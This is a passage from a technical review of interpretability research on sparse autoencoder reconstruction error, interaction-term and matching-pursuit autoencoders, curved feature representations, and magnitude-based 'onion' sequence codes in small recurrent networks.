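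The figures for earlier components can't arise in this trivial way, so the nonlinear error isn't pure noise. One explanation is that neighbouring layers share many features and their SAEs drop the same weak ones. Another is that the components contain more information separately than in their sum. If attention adds one feature and the MLP adds another with an overlapping direction, a linear function of the total may fail to separate them, while a function of the parts can. Both explanations require only features that are ordinary directions, but a nonlinear feature computed in an earlier layer could also explain the figures.

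### Other ways for linear features to leave error

Several recent theoretical papers assume that features are directions that add together, then examine how an SAE would represent them. They show how much reconstruction error can arise even without nonlinear features.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an SAE whose latents have exactly the true feature directions. In one example, two features have opposite directions and the values 1 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, so the SAE's latents have the values 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. The reconstruction is still perfect, so an SAE can get the features badly wrong without any reconstruction error.

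In another example, the features along the three directions 120 degrees apart have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0, missing two of them entirely. This time the reconstruction is wrong too, and the error has a quarter of the activation's squared length. A search with two latents could remove that error completely, but it would give the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0, each 0.3 too low.

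Cui and colleagues also present a theorem that the true directions minimise reconstruction error for any SAE with at least as many latents as features. This can't be right as stated, because their loss has no sparsity penalty. Four ReLU latents pointing up, down, left and right would reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, whereas the three true directions leave the error just described. But the examples don't depend on the theorem, and neither does their result that the problem disappears when features are so rare that they almost never occur together.

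Features that depend on one another cause a different kind of error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses what a dictionary trained with an L1 penalty can leave in the error. The dictionaries it studies have no encoder and hence no amortisation gap. A dictionary that lacks some feature could reduce its error by changing an existing latent to cover part of that feature, but the latent would then have to be active more often or more strongly, which increases the penalty. If the missing feature varies widely while every latent is off, the change would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so an ordinary direction can stay in the error indefinitely.

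The balance changes if the missing feature appears only when a certain latent is active. For example, every Labrador is a dog, so a "Labrador" feature never varies while the "dog" latent is off. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary with a "dog" latent must then mix some of the Labrador direction into it, even if the two directions are perpendicular. The latent therefore points between them and is slightly wrong for Labradors and for every other dog. This is introduced error, and gradient pursuit would not remove it because the fault is in a learned direction.

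Shrinkage from an L1 penalty can also create a floor on reconstruction error by itself. Even if each activation has its own latent, the best dictionary still makes every reconstruction shorter than the original activation by a fixed amount, which depends on the strength of the penalty. Dorrell finds that adding latents stops helping once all errors are shorter than that amount. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have no L1 penalty, so they don't have this floor.

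Dorrell's results also varied with the text. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, all of the roughly 14 million pairs of latents he tested met his conditions on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but some pairs failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. In code, the error also contained patterns that an optimal dictionary would have captured, especially around latents that respond to whitespace. Meeting the conditions doesn't show that a dictionary is optimal, because they are necessary but not sufficient.

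A single direction can increase an SAE's reconstruction error if its variance is large enough. Delisle and Tan found that one direction often dominates the variance of activations. One latent would be enough to reconstruct it, but TopK SAEs typically use between 38 and 106 latents that point partly along the dominant direction and partly elsewhere, and the parts that point elsewhere have to cancel. The set of latents differs between training runs. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error on everything else fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It fell by only 1% to 5% in the other models they tested, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain much of the error in most SAEs.

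Finally, the dense component may consist of linear features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, consider text in which a model reasons step by step. In their simplified picture, the activation has a stable part, which tracks a cue such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with how the same reasoning is phrased. The varying part is Gaussian and spreads evenly over many perpendicular directions. They assume that the dictionary contains all of these directions and that the search is perfect.

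Even so, a sparse code captures the cue and loses most of the rest. Ma and colleagues prove that K latents can capture at most a fraction K(2 log(2n) + 2)/n of the variance spread over n directions. With K = 60 and n = 3,583, which is one less than the dimension of Gemma 2 9B's activations, the limit is 33%. Calculating the expected share directly gives about 13%. About seven eighths of the resulting error is linear, which fits the view that a dense component would appear mainly in the linear error. The dense component is still a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a single number, as the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis requires, but too many of them are active at once for a sparse code to capture.

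## Autoencoders that allow curved or interacting features

If features interact, an autoencoder that can express interactions should reconstruct activations better than an ordinary SAE with the same width and L0. In the French quotation example, an ordinary decoder with latents for French and quotation marks returns (3, 4, 2). Adding a term for the product of the two latents' values lets the decoder return the true activation, (3.8, 3.4, 2).

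A lower error would still be ambiguous, because interaction terms can also correct an encoder's mistakes. Suppose the three features with directions 120 degrees apart each have the value 0 or 2. When only the first two are present, the encoder gives each a value of 1, and an ordinary decoder returns (0.5, 0.87) instead of (1, 1.73). If the decoder also adds (0.5, 0.87) times the product of the two encoded values, the reconstruction is exact. Adding one such term for each pair removes the error on every token, even though the features combine only by addition.

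A convincing test for interacting features needs two comparisons. Retraining the same architecture without the interaction terms would show whether a drop in reconstruction error comes from other changes, such as extra parameters. Pairing a linear decoder with a better encoder would show whether the interaction terms only compensate for the encoder's inaccurate estimates of feature activations. If the interaction terms do not reduce the error, the result is easier to interpret, provided that training worked.

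### Decoders with interaction terms

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, first trained an ordinary TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second network then predicted the SAE's error from the latents' values f:

error ≈ Wf + b + g(½[(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²])

Each latent i has a learned vector vᵢ of 300 numbers, the squares apply to each coordinate separately, and g is a small network that maps the result back to an activation. The bracket, with the factor of ½, equals the sum of vᵢfᵢ × vⱼfⱼ over all pairs of latents, so it is zero unless at least two latents are active. (The paper prints the ½ in front of the first square only, presumably by mistake.)

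The second network reduced the error on held-out text by 23%, but 95.5% of its correction came from the linear term Wf. Adding Wf to the SAE's output, Df + c, gives (D + W)f + c, which is still an ordinary decoder but with different directions. Most of the gain must therefore come from directions that fit the data better. The baseline probably had a lot of error that better directions could remove, since Claflin limited it to the 250 strongest latents on each token. Its error was 0.37, compared with the 0.14 that the paper reports for the SAE itself.

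Claflin then trained all the parts together, with 1,024 active latents. The error was 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an SAE, the paper's headline 41% improvement. The linear term again accounted for most of the improvement. The table shows how much each part reduced the harm that reconstructions do to next-token predictions. KL divergence measures how far the predictions move from the original ones.

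| Part added to the SAE | KL divergence, trained in sequence | KL divergence, trained together | Next-token loss, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | −29.8% | −50.9% | −25.7% |
| Interaction term | −0.9% | −8.6% | −4.2% |
| Both | −29.8% | −51.9% | −26.2% |

With the linear term in place, the interaction term adds at most one percentage point. Claflin stresses that the interaction term alone achieves a sixth of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters, but the linear term provides nearly all of that same improvement.

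It is also unclear why a redundant linear term helps so much. Two matrices that add up to one decoder may learn faster, which would matter here because 5 million tokens is very little training for an SAE of this size. If the paper's error figures are on the same scale, the plain SAE with an error of 0.136 has a lower error than the jointly trained model.

As a control, Claflin trained a second SAE on the errors and found no significant improvement. This suggests the errors contained few other directions that an SAE could easily find, but it doesn't show that the gain required interactions. The paper gives no reconstruction error for a jointly trained model without the interaction term, or for a plain SAE with the same 496 million parameters, which would have about 77,500 latents.

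Claflin also changed the strength of one pattern in the interaction term and measured the effect on formal and emotional words. The two properties had a non-additive effect on the model's output (p = 0.027), while changing the linear term had no such effect. But the later layers are nonlinear, so even additive activations can affect the output non-additively.

A cleaner comparison comes from Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*. They keep the ordinary encoder and add products of two and three latents to the decoder:

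x̂ = c + Az + λ₂B(z⊗z) + λ₃Γ(z⊗z⊗z)

z is the list of latent values, z⊗z is the list of their pairwise products, and each column of B is the vector that the decoder adds for one pair. When λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, this is an ordinary SAE.

The 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, too many to give each pair its own vector. The decoder therefore compresses z to 64 or 128 weighted sums, squares each sum, and maps the squares back to an activation. It does the same with cubes. This limits the squares to shifting the reconstruction in at most 64 or 128 independent directions.

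Koromilas and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 300 or 500 million tokens, with 64 active latents. They tried TopK and two variants, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries, so the first latents have to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest. The table gives the mean squared error with and without the interaction terms.

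| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.04 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 → 1.65 | 1.58 → 1.68 | 1.69 → 1.64 |

At this rounding, the interaction terms raised the error in seven cases, left it unchanged in two, and lowered it in three, all Matryoshka SAEs. The best polynomial decoder can't be worse than the best linear one, so the increases must come from training. Still, if pairwise interactions caused much of the SAE error, one would expect the error to drop clearly in at least one case. Allowing more than 64 squares and cubes didn't help on GPT-2 small either. The experiment is weaker evidence about a network in which every interacting pair has its own direction, because the compressed terms could express only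 a few of those directions.

The paper's main evidence for PolySAE comes from probing, in which a classifier guesses a property of a text, such as its topic, from the value of a single latent. PolySAE raised scores by about 8 points on average, and from 67.1 to 77.9 for TopK on GPT-2 small. But PolySAE also changes the linear term by requiring the directions that combine the latents to be perpendicular. In an ablation on GPT-2 small, adding this constraint to a polynomial decoder raised the score from 75.0 to 77.9. The paper does not include a control with the same constraint and no interaction terms, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the interactions.

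Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 by adding the ordinary directions of two latents, without their interaction vector. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone pipeline. They report that the learned interactions can steer the model, but this result is evidence that PolySAE learns useful linear directions. They name the bilinear autoencoder of Dooms and Gauderis (2025), which multiplies coordinates of the activation instead of sparse latents, as the closest relative of their method.

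### Choosing latents one at a time

The second approach keeps the linear decoder and improves the encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, introduce the matching-pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE. Its encoder starts with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained. In each round, it takes three steps:

1. It computes the dot product of the residual with every direction in the dictionary.
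2. It selects the latent with the highest result and adds that result to the latent's value.
3. It subtracts the same multiple of the latent's direction from the residual.

The next table shows this for the activation (1, 1.73), where the true feature values are 2, 2 and 0. The first two latents tie in round 1, and the encoder selects the first.

| Round | Residual at the start | Dot products | Selected latent | Amount | Squared error afterwards |
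|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, −2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1.73) | 0, 1.5, −1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

After three rounds, the values are 1.75, 1.5 and 0, and further rounds bring them closer to 2, 2 and 0. An ordinary encoder leaves a squared error of 1. So MP-SAE, with the same two latents and a linear decoder, removes most of the error that the interaction terms removed earlier.

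After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the direction the encoder just used. The dot products in later rounds depend on which latents the encoder chose earlier, so they are not linear functions of the original activation. MP-SAE can therefore find features that combine additively but that no linear probe can read. Costa and colleagues suggest that such features could explain the dark matter, and point out that the activation may still have the form x = Dz.

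MP-SAE is designed for hierarchies such as "dog" and "Labrador", in which a parent's direction is perpendicular to its children's directions but the children's directions may overlap. A synthetic test used 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the directions of parents and children, which is the error Dorrell derived for optimal dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of relation unless the siblings overlapped heavily.

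The tests on real activations mostly used vision models. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on the final layers of SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT, with 25 times as many latents as dimensions. MP-SAE had a higher R² than the other SAEs at comparable sparsity in all four models. Letting MP-SAE use more latents after training never increased its error, while TopK SAEs sometimes got worse.

This advantage could come from features that are hard to read linearly, or from more accurate values for features that an ordinary encoder also finds. Extra parameters can't explain it, because MP-SAE uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, so it has about half as many parameters as an SAE of equal width with a separate encoder matrix. MP-SAE does use more computation, since each round compares the residual with the whole dictionary. The advantage also can't come from expressing interactions, because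 the decoder is linear.

Running the same search on an ordinary SAE's dictionary could separate these explanations. In Gemma 2 9B, gradient pursuit reduced the total error only slightly. If MP-SAE reduces the error by more than that on the same activations, most of its advantage must come from learning a different dictionary. One would then have to check whether linear probes can read the new latents. The comparison on vision models includes neither step.

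### The regions an encoder can select

An encoder also limits where in activation space a latent can be active. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes these regions for the common SAE types. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent is active where its score is among the k highest, which is a wedge-shaped region. None of these latents can be active only at medium values of a feature when its low, medium and high values lie along the same direction.

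Their alternative, SpaDE, replaces dot products with distances. Each latent i has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and the encoder computes

z = Sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²).

Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining values sum to one. For example, let the prototypes lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, with λ = 1. At x = 2, only the second latent is active. At x = 1.2, the latents are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and a decoder with the same three points returns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The second latent is active for medium values and zero at both extremes. Hindupur and colleagues include onion representations among the codes that need such an encoder.

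In two-dimensional data with several clusters, one cluster couldn't be separated from the others by a straight line. SpaDE had a latent specific to that cluster, but ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did not. In another test, the clusters had different numbers of dimensions, and TopK had high errors on those with more dimensions than its k.

These data suit SpaDE because each point belongs to a single cluster, whereas a language model's activation combines many features at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance on Llama 3.1 8B, while the ordinary SAEs in the same comparison explained at least 84%.

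The paper also proves a result that may explain the gap. If an activation is the sum of a point on one curve and a point on another, as it might be for a day and a month, then each prototype that lies close to the data must represent a combination of the two. Seven days and twelve months need 84 such prototypes, but only 19 ordinary latents. SpaDE therefore gives up additivity in exchange for more flexible regions, and on real activations this seems to hurt more than it helps.

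### How ordinary latents cover a curve

The same paper asks how SAEs with ordinary latents represent curved features. It models an activation as a sum of points, each on its own low-dimensional curve or surface (a manifold). This keeps composition as addition and gives up only the claim that features are one-dimensional. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account from the interpretability company behind the study, describes three ways in which latents can cover such a shape:

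- In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents works as a coordinate system for the whole shape.
- In shattering, different latents are active on different parts of the shape, such as one for each day of the week.
- In dilution, many latents are active on overlapping parts, and no small group covers the whole shape.

The first test used artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, four of which were present at a time. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to compact capture when k was about 4, and a higher k led to dilution.

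For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five types of SAE at layer 19 on 500 million tokens, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. They collected activations for concepts with a natural order or shape, such as ages, temperatures, years and colours. For each shape, they added latents to a group one at a time and measured how much of the shape's variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents passed the shape's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. Part of this excess is unavoidable because latent values are never negative, so a circle around zero takes at least three latents even though it lies in a plane.

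Individual latents cover recognisable pieces of a shape. For temperature, one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. For calendar years, some latents track the decade, while others are active on years with the same final digit. Different SAEs learned different latents, but each SAE's latents together gave similar coordinates along the same shape.

Covering a curve in pieces can leave little error, as the tiled circle showed, and the SAEs in this study reconstructed most of the variance without any curved latents. An autoencoder with curved latents might therefore need fewer latents but not have a much lower error. One could estimate how much error curvature causes by comparing the error within a known shape's own subspace with the error on equally common straight features.

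The study also compared ways of finding such shapes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found their circles by grouping latents with similar directions, but this method failed to separate the groups in a test with three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Grouping latents by whether they are active together worked better, and so did an Ising model, which estimates for each pair whether one latent's activity makes the other's more or less likely, given the activity of all the other latents. Latents that cover different parts of a curve can have quite different directions, so the earlier search may have missed some curved features.

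### The effect on the nonlinear error

None of these studies splits the remaining error into linear and nonlinear parts. Costa and colleagues come closest. They cite the nonlinear error and call MP-SAE's higher R² "indirect evidence" that it captures some of what ordinary SAEs miss. But R² measures the total error, and gradient pursuit reduced the total error while having little effect on the nonlinear part.

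A direct test would compare four autoencoders with the same width and L0 on the same activations, one for each pairing of an ordinary or sequential encoder with a linear or polynomial decoder. If the sequential encoder alone reduced the nonlinear error, the cause would be additive features that an ordinary encoder reads badly. If the error fell only with the polynomial decoder's interaction terms, even when the encoder was sequential, that would be much better evidence of non-additive features. Because the sequential encoder also makes mistakes, the comparison would have to be repeated on artificial activations with purely additive features, to measure how much the interaction terms help when the features don't interact.

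## Sequences stored by magnitude in small recurrent networks

SAE error is indirect evidence about features, because nobody knows which features a language model uses. A small network with a simple task is easier to study because researchers know what information its state must contain and can test ideas about how the network stores it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that repeat a list of symbols. The smallest networks marked a symbol's position by the size of its vector instead of its direction. The paper presents this as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, though whether the encoding counts as nonlinear depends on the definition of "linear".

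### A memory with gates

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a state, which is a list of N numbers that it updates after each token. The state is its only memory of what it has read. (A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can look back at its activations for all earlier tokens.)

The networks in this study are gated recurrent units, or GRUs. At step t, a GRU computes a candidate uₜ from the new token and the old state, and then mixes the candidate with the old state:

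hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate, and zₜ is the update gate, a list of N numbers between 0 and 1 that also depends on the new token and the old state. The candidate replaces the old value where the gate is 1, and the old value stays where the gate is 0. If the gate is 0.2, the old value is 0.5 and the candidate is 1, the new value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate.

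### The repeat task

The network reads between one and nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, followed by a "start" marker. It must then output the same symbols in the same order, receiving each output as its next input.

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers to repeat a million random sequences, with five runs for each size. On 5,000 new sequences, the networks with 48 numbers repeated 95% without a mistake, those with 64 numbers repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated essentially all.

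When the network reaches the start marker, its state has to contain the whole list. There are about 20 trillion possible lists of nine symbols, so the network can't have a separate memory for each. It needs a systematic way to combine symbols with positions.

### First hypothesis: a subspace for each position

The obvious guess, and the one that fits the linear picture, is that the state reserves a separate subspace for each position.

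The team tested this by copying parts of one state into another. Suppose the network has read "f d g c". The team copies the contents of the first and third subspaces from the state for another sequence, "b h a k", into the state for "f d g c". If they have found the right subspaces, the network should then output "b d a c", a sequence it never read.

The subspaces may not line up with the state's coordinates, so a variant of distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the state and assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. It can give some positions more coordinates than others, which makes sense here because every list has a first symbol but few have a ninth. The GRU's weights stay fixed, and the edit counts as a success only if the entire output is correct.

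The edit succeeded 100% of the time in networks with 1,024 numbers, 91% with 512, 18% with 256, 1% with 128, and never with 64 or 48.

### Second hypothesis: a subspace for each pair

The smaller networks might instead store pairs of neighbouring symbols. The list "b d a c" contains the pairs (b, d), (d, a) and (a, c). A network that has just output d could find the pair that starts with d and output its second member, a. This only works with feedback, since each output depends on the previous one.

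Looking up pairs can't fully solve the task, because in "b d b c" the symbol b starts two different pairs. In about 64% of random nine-symbol lists, some symbol appears at least twice before the last position, so the lookup can give two answers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a network storing pairs must also have another mechanism.

Their test is the same exchange, except that replacing any symbol other than the first or last means replacing two subspaces, because the symbol belongs to two pairs. The second sequence must also have the right neighbours on either side of the symbol. They replaced only one symbol at a time, because replacing more would overwrite most of the state and be too easy.

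This edit succeeded 97% of the time at 256 numbers, 54% at 128, and 1% at both 64 and 48. It also succeeded in the two largest sizes, but that is little evidence about pairs, because any network with a separate subspace for each position passes the pair test automatically.

### Third hypothesis: a size for each position

The update gates gave a clue to how the smallest networks might work. In a network with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, the gates for different coordinates closed sharply at different positions in the sequence. Each gate froze its coordinate's value when it closed, which created a separate subspace for each position. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together.

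Gates that close gradually give each symbol a different size. Suppose every coordinate has the same gate, with values of 1, 0.29 and 0.10 for the first three symbols, and the candidate depends only on the new symbol. The first symbol enters at full size, and the next two updates multiply it by 0.71 and 0.90, so it ends at 0.64. The second ends at 0.29 × 0.90 = 0.26, and the third at 0.10. Each symbol is about 0.4 times as large as the one before it. If the gates were all 0.5, the sizes would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, with the most recent symbol the largest.

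Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. A symbol has the same direction wherever it appears in the list, and its position determines the magnitude. The network outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, then removes that contribution so that the next symbol's is the largest.

To test the idea, they tried to replace a symbol by adding a single vector to the state:

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (new symbol's vector − old symbol's vector)

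The scale at position j is sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b. The exponential term lets the size shrink by a constant factor per position, and the other two terms allow a linear adjustment. Training finds a vector for each of the 30 symbols, and g, γ, β and b for each coordinate. This edit uses only the position, the old symbol and the new one, whereas the exchanges copy from another state.

| Numbers in the state | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Size for each position |
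|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

As a control, the team fixed γ and β at 1, and the success rate fell to 21%. Taken literally, these settings still let the size change with position, but only linearly. The control is therefore evidence that the shape of the decline matters, but it doesn't measure how well an edit would work if it ignored position entirely.

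The last column shows a weakness of the test, because the edit also works in the large networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. This is possible because sⱼ has a separate scale for each coordinate. If some coordinates have a large scale only at early positions and others only at later ones, the "sizes" amount to separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which gates in all the networks start open and close in sequence, and a mixture of decay rates can approximate the sharp closures well enough.

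A successful edit is therefore not enough to show that a network marks position by magnitude. For the smallest networks, that conclusion also depends on the failure of both subspace edits and on the gate pattern.

### A toy model

Csordás and colleagues also built a model that stores sequences this way by design. It adds the first symbol's vector to its memory at a scale of 1, the second at a scale of γ, the third at γ², and so on. At the start marker, the scale returns to 1 and its sign flips, so the model subtracts each symbol it outputs. The model learns only the symbols' vectors and the output layer. With γ = 0.4, all five runs repeated every validation sequence correctly.

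The sequence (b, a, b) adds b's vector at scale 1, a's at 0.4 and b's again at 0.16. If the symbols' vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the memory then holds 0.4 on a and 1.16 on b. At each decoding step, the model outputs the symbol with the largest value and subtracts that symbol's vector at the current scale.

| Step | Value on a | Value on b | Output | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
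| 1 | 0.4 | 1.16 | b | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | a | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | b | 0.16 |

The value 1.16 on b combines both occurrences of b. The model can separate them because the first symbol always has a scale of 1, so whatever remains on b after subtracting 1 must come from later positions. Changing the sequence to (b, c, b) means subtracting 0.4 from a and adding 0.4 to c, which is the edit the team applied to the GRUs.

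This only works if the first symbol always has the largest value. The worst case is a list in which every later symbol is the same, because their contributions then pile up on one vector. They add up to

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ),

which is less than 1 only if γ is less than 0.5. With γ = 0.6, the list (a, b, b, b) gives 1 on a and 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176 on b, and the model would wrongly output b first. With γ = 0.4, the later symbols can never add up to more than 0.67. The same argument applies at every later step, since removing a layer leaves a shorter list of the same form at a smaller scale. (For lists of at most nine symbols, the exact limit is about 0.501.)

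A small γ makes the largest value easier to identify but makes late symbols tiny. The ninth symbol has a scale of 0.0007 at γ = 0.4 and 0.000003 at γ = 0.2.

### Reading the state with probes

If the small networks use an onion code, a decoder that reads all positions at once should fail, and one that removes symbols one at a time should succeed. Csordás and colleagues trained five probes to recover the list from the state. The linear probe and the two-layer network predict every symbol in one step. Two others are new GRUs, only one of which receives its own outputs as feedback. The fifth, the onion probe, follows the toy model. It predicts the dominant symbol, subtracts that symbol's vector at a learned scale, and repeats.

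The team also trained GRUs that received only blank tokens while answering. These networks can't use an onion code the way the toy model does, because the blank tokens don't indicate which symbol to remove. The table compares the two kinds of network at size 64.

| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Two-layer network | 4% | 95% |
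| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

A list counts as correct only if every symbol in it is correct, so a score of 1% doesn't mean that the linear probe learned nothing. In the toy model, for instance, a linear probe can always identify the first symbol, because that symbol has the largest value. Later symbols are harder to identify because the right answer depends on what the earlier symbols contributed.

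The onion probe, like the onion edit, succeeds on both kinds of network, so its 97% accuracy isn't specific to onion codes. The large gap between one-step probes and probes with feedback is better evidence. The two-layer probe's failure also shows that a little extra nonlinearity isn't enough to read the state, at least at that size.

### Why only small networks with feedback

Csordás and colleagues attribute the onion code to a shortage of dimensions. Giving each symbol a different direction at each position takes 30 × 9 = 270 directions (the paper rounds this up to 300), but the smallest networks have only 48 or 64 dimensions. An onion code needs only 30 directions, which can all be perpendicular even in 48 dimensions.

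*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar pressure in a task where a network has to output a feature some number of steps after receiving it. A network that tracks d features over a delay of τ steps has to distinguish d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age. Networks with two-dimensional states reportedly maintained five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with any longer delay. The number of combinations was nearly constant over the first three cases, at five, six and six.

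But the networks without feedback show that 64 dimensions are enough for a linear code of the repeat task. At that size, the edit for pairs succeeded in 95% of cases and the edit for single positions in 37%, so these networks mostly store pairs in separate subspaces. They also repeated the lists slightly more accurately than the networks with feedback (100% compared with 97%). Fitting 270 directions into 64 dimensions is less surprising given superposition, since the directions needn't be perpendicular and at most nine are in use at once.

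Lack of space therefore can't be the only reason that networks with 64 numbers learn an onion code. Feedback alone isn't enough either, because large networks with feedback store positions in separate subspaces. The code seems to appear when space is tight and feedback makes it usable. It may have an advantage at 48 numbers, because the networks without feedback didn't learn the task well at that size, and no edit worked on them more than about a quarter of the time.

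The earlier searches for subspaces are unlikely to have failed because the small states had too few dimensions for the search method. The same method found subspaces for pairs in the networks without feedback, which are just as small.

### Limits of the code

An onion code works for recalling a list from first to last, or from last to first if the latest symbol is stored with the largest magnitude. It can't serve as a general memory, because finding the seventh symbol would require removing the first six, and a mistake on any of them would corrupt the rest. Csordás and colleagues say it is unclear whether such codes are useful for more complex, realistic tasks.

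Numerical precision limits the length of the list. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. If a symbol appeared in the first and ninth positions of the toy model, its value would be 1.0007, which bf16 would round to 1, losing the ninth symbol. The GRUs nonetheless learned the code easily in bf16. The team suspects that the GRUs spread the code redundantly over many coordinates, but leaves open how much such a code can hold.

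The code appeared only in small networks, which is the most important limit on applying this result to language models. Csordás and colleagues argue that size relative to the task may matter more than absolute size, since a large language model also has far more features than dimensions. They expected similar codes in other gated networks and thought transformers and state-space models might learn them too, but they tested only GRUs.

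### A spiral in a word-repetition network

In the most direct follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, published two years later, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a network that repeats English words one speech sound (phoneme) at a time. The network is an LSTM, an older relative of the GRU that has two state vectors instead of one. Here, each vector has 128 numbers. Another group had trained the network on the 30,000 most frequent English words, using 42 phonemes.

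Momeni and colleagues isolated each sound's contribution by subtracting the state before the sound from the state after it. The contributions got smaller from one position to the next, as an onion code requires. They stayed the same size in untrained networks, so the decline is learned. But the direction of a given sound's contribution also changed with position. It was similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones.

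The team therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a sound's vector shrinks and also rotates by a fixed angle at each step. They compared it with other codes by editing one sound in a word, adding the same kind of vector that Csordás and colleagues used. Many of these edits turn a real word into a nonword.

| How a sound's vector may change with position | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| One fixed direction, with any size at each position | 64% |
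| Onion: each coordinate has its own exponential and straight-line terms | 65% |
| Straight line only, separately for each coordinate | 66% |
| Spiral: exponential decay and rotation | 73% |
| Almost unrestricted | 78% |

The edit in the first row is the strictest test of a magnitude code so far, because it can change only the vector's size. The onion edit gives each coordinate its own scale, so it can also change the vector's direction, but this adds only about one percentage point here. Size alone therefore accounts for most of the successful edits in this network, and rotation accounts for about half of the remaining gap to the almost unrestricted edit.

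A straight-line decline also works as well as the onion formula in this network, whereas an edit with straight-line scaling reached only 21% in the GRUs. The shape of the decline may depend on the task. English words are short, and the onion and spiral edits differed mainly from the fourth position onwards, where the sizes become hard to tell apart.

The search for a separate subspace for each position succeeded for 10% of real-word targets and no non-word targets. On real-word targets, the onion edit succeeded 90% of the time and the spiral edit 93%. Edits were also more likely to succeed when the result sounded like English. When the team excluded targets with three-sound sequences that never occur in the training words, the spiral edit's success rate rose from 72% to 87%.

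Rotation might connect the onion codes of small networks with the linear codes of large ones. If a sound's vector turned by a right angle into a new dimension at each step, every position would have its own subspace. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle approaches a right angle as networks get bigger. They studied only one trained network, so nobody knows yet whether the angle depends on network size.

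They also looked for the code in recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to short sentences. The change in brain activity from one sound to the next got smaller later in a word (the correlation with position was −0.38), and this wasn't only because later sounds are easier to predict. The recordings contained too few repetitions to test for rotation. The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the brain uses the size of the change to keep track of order.

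### Other networks

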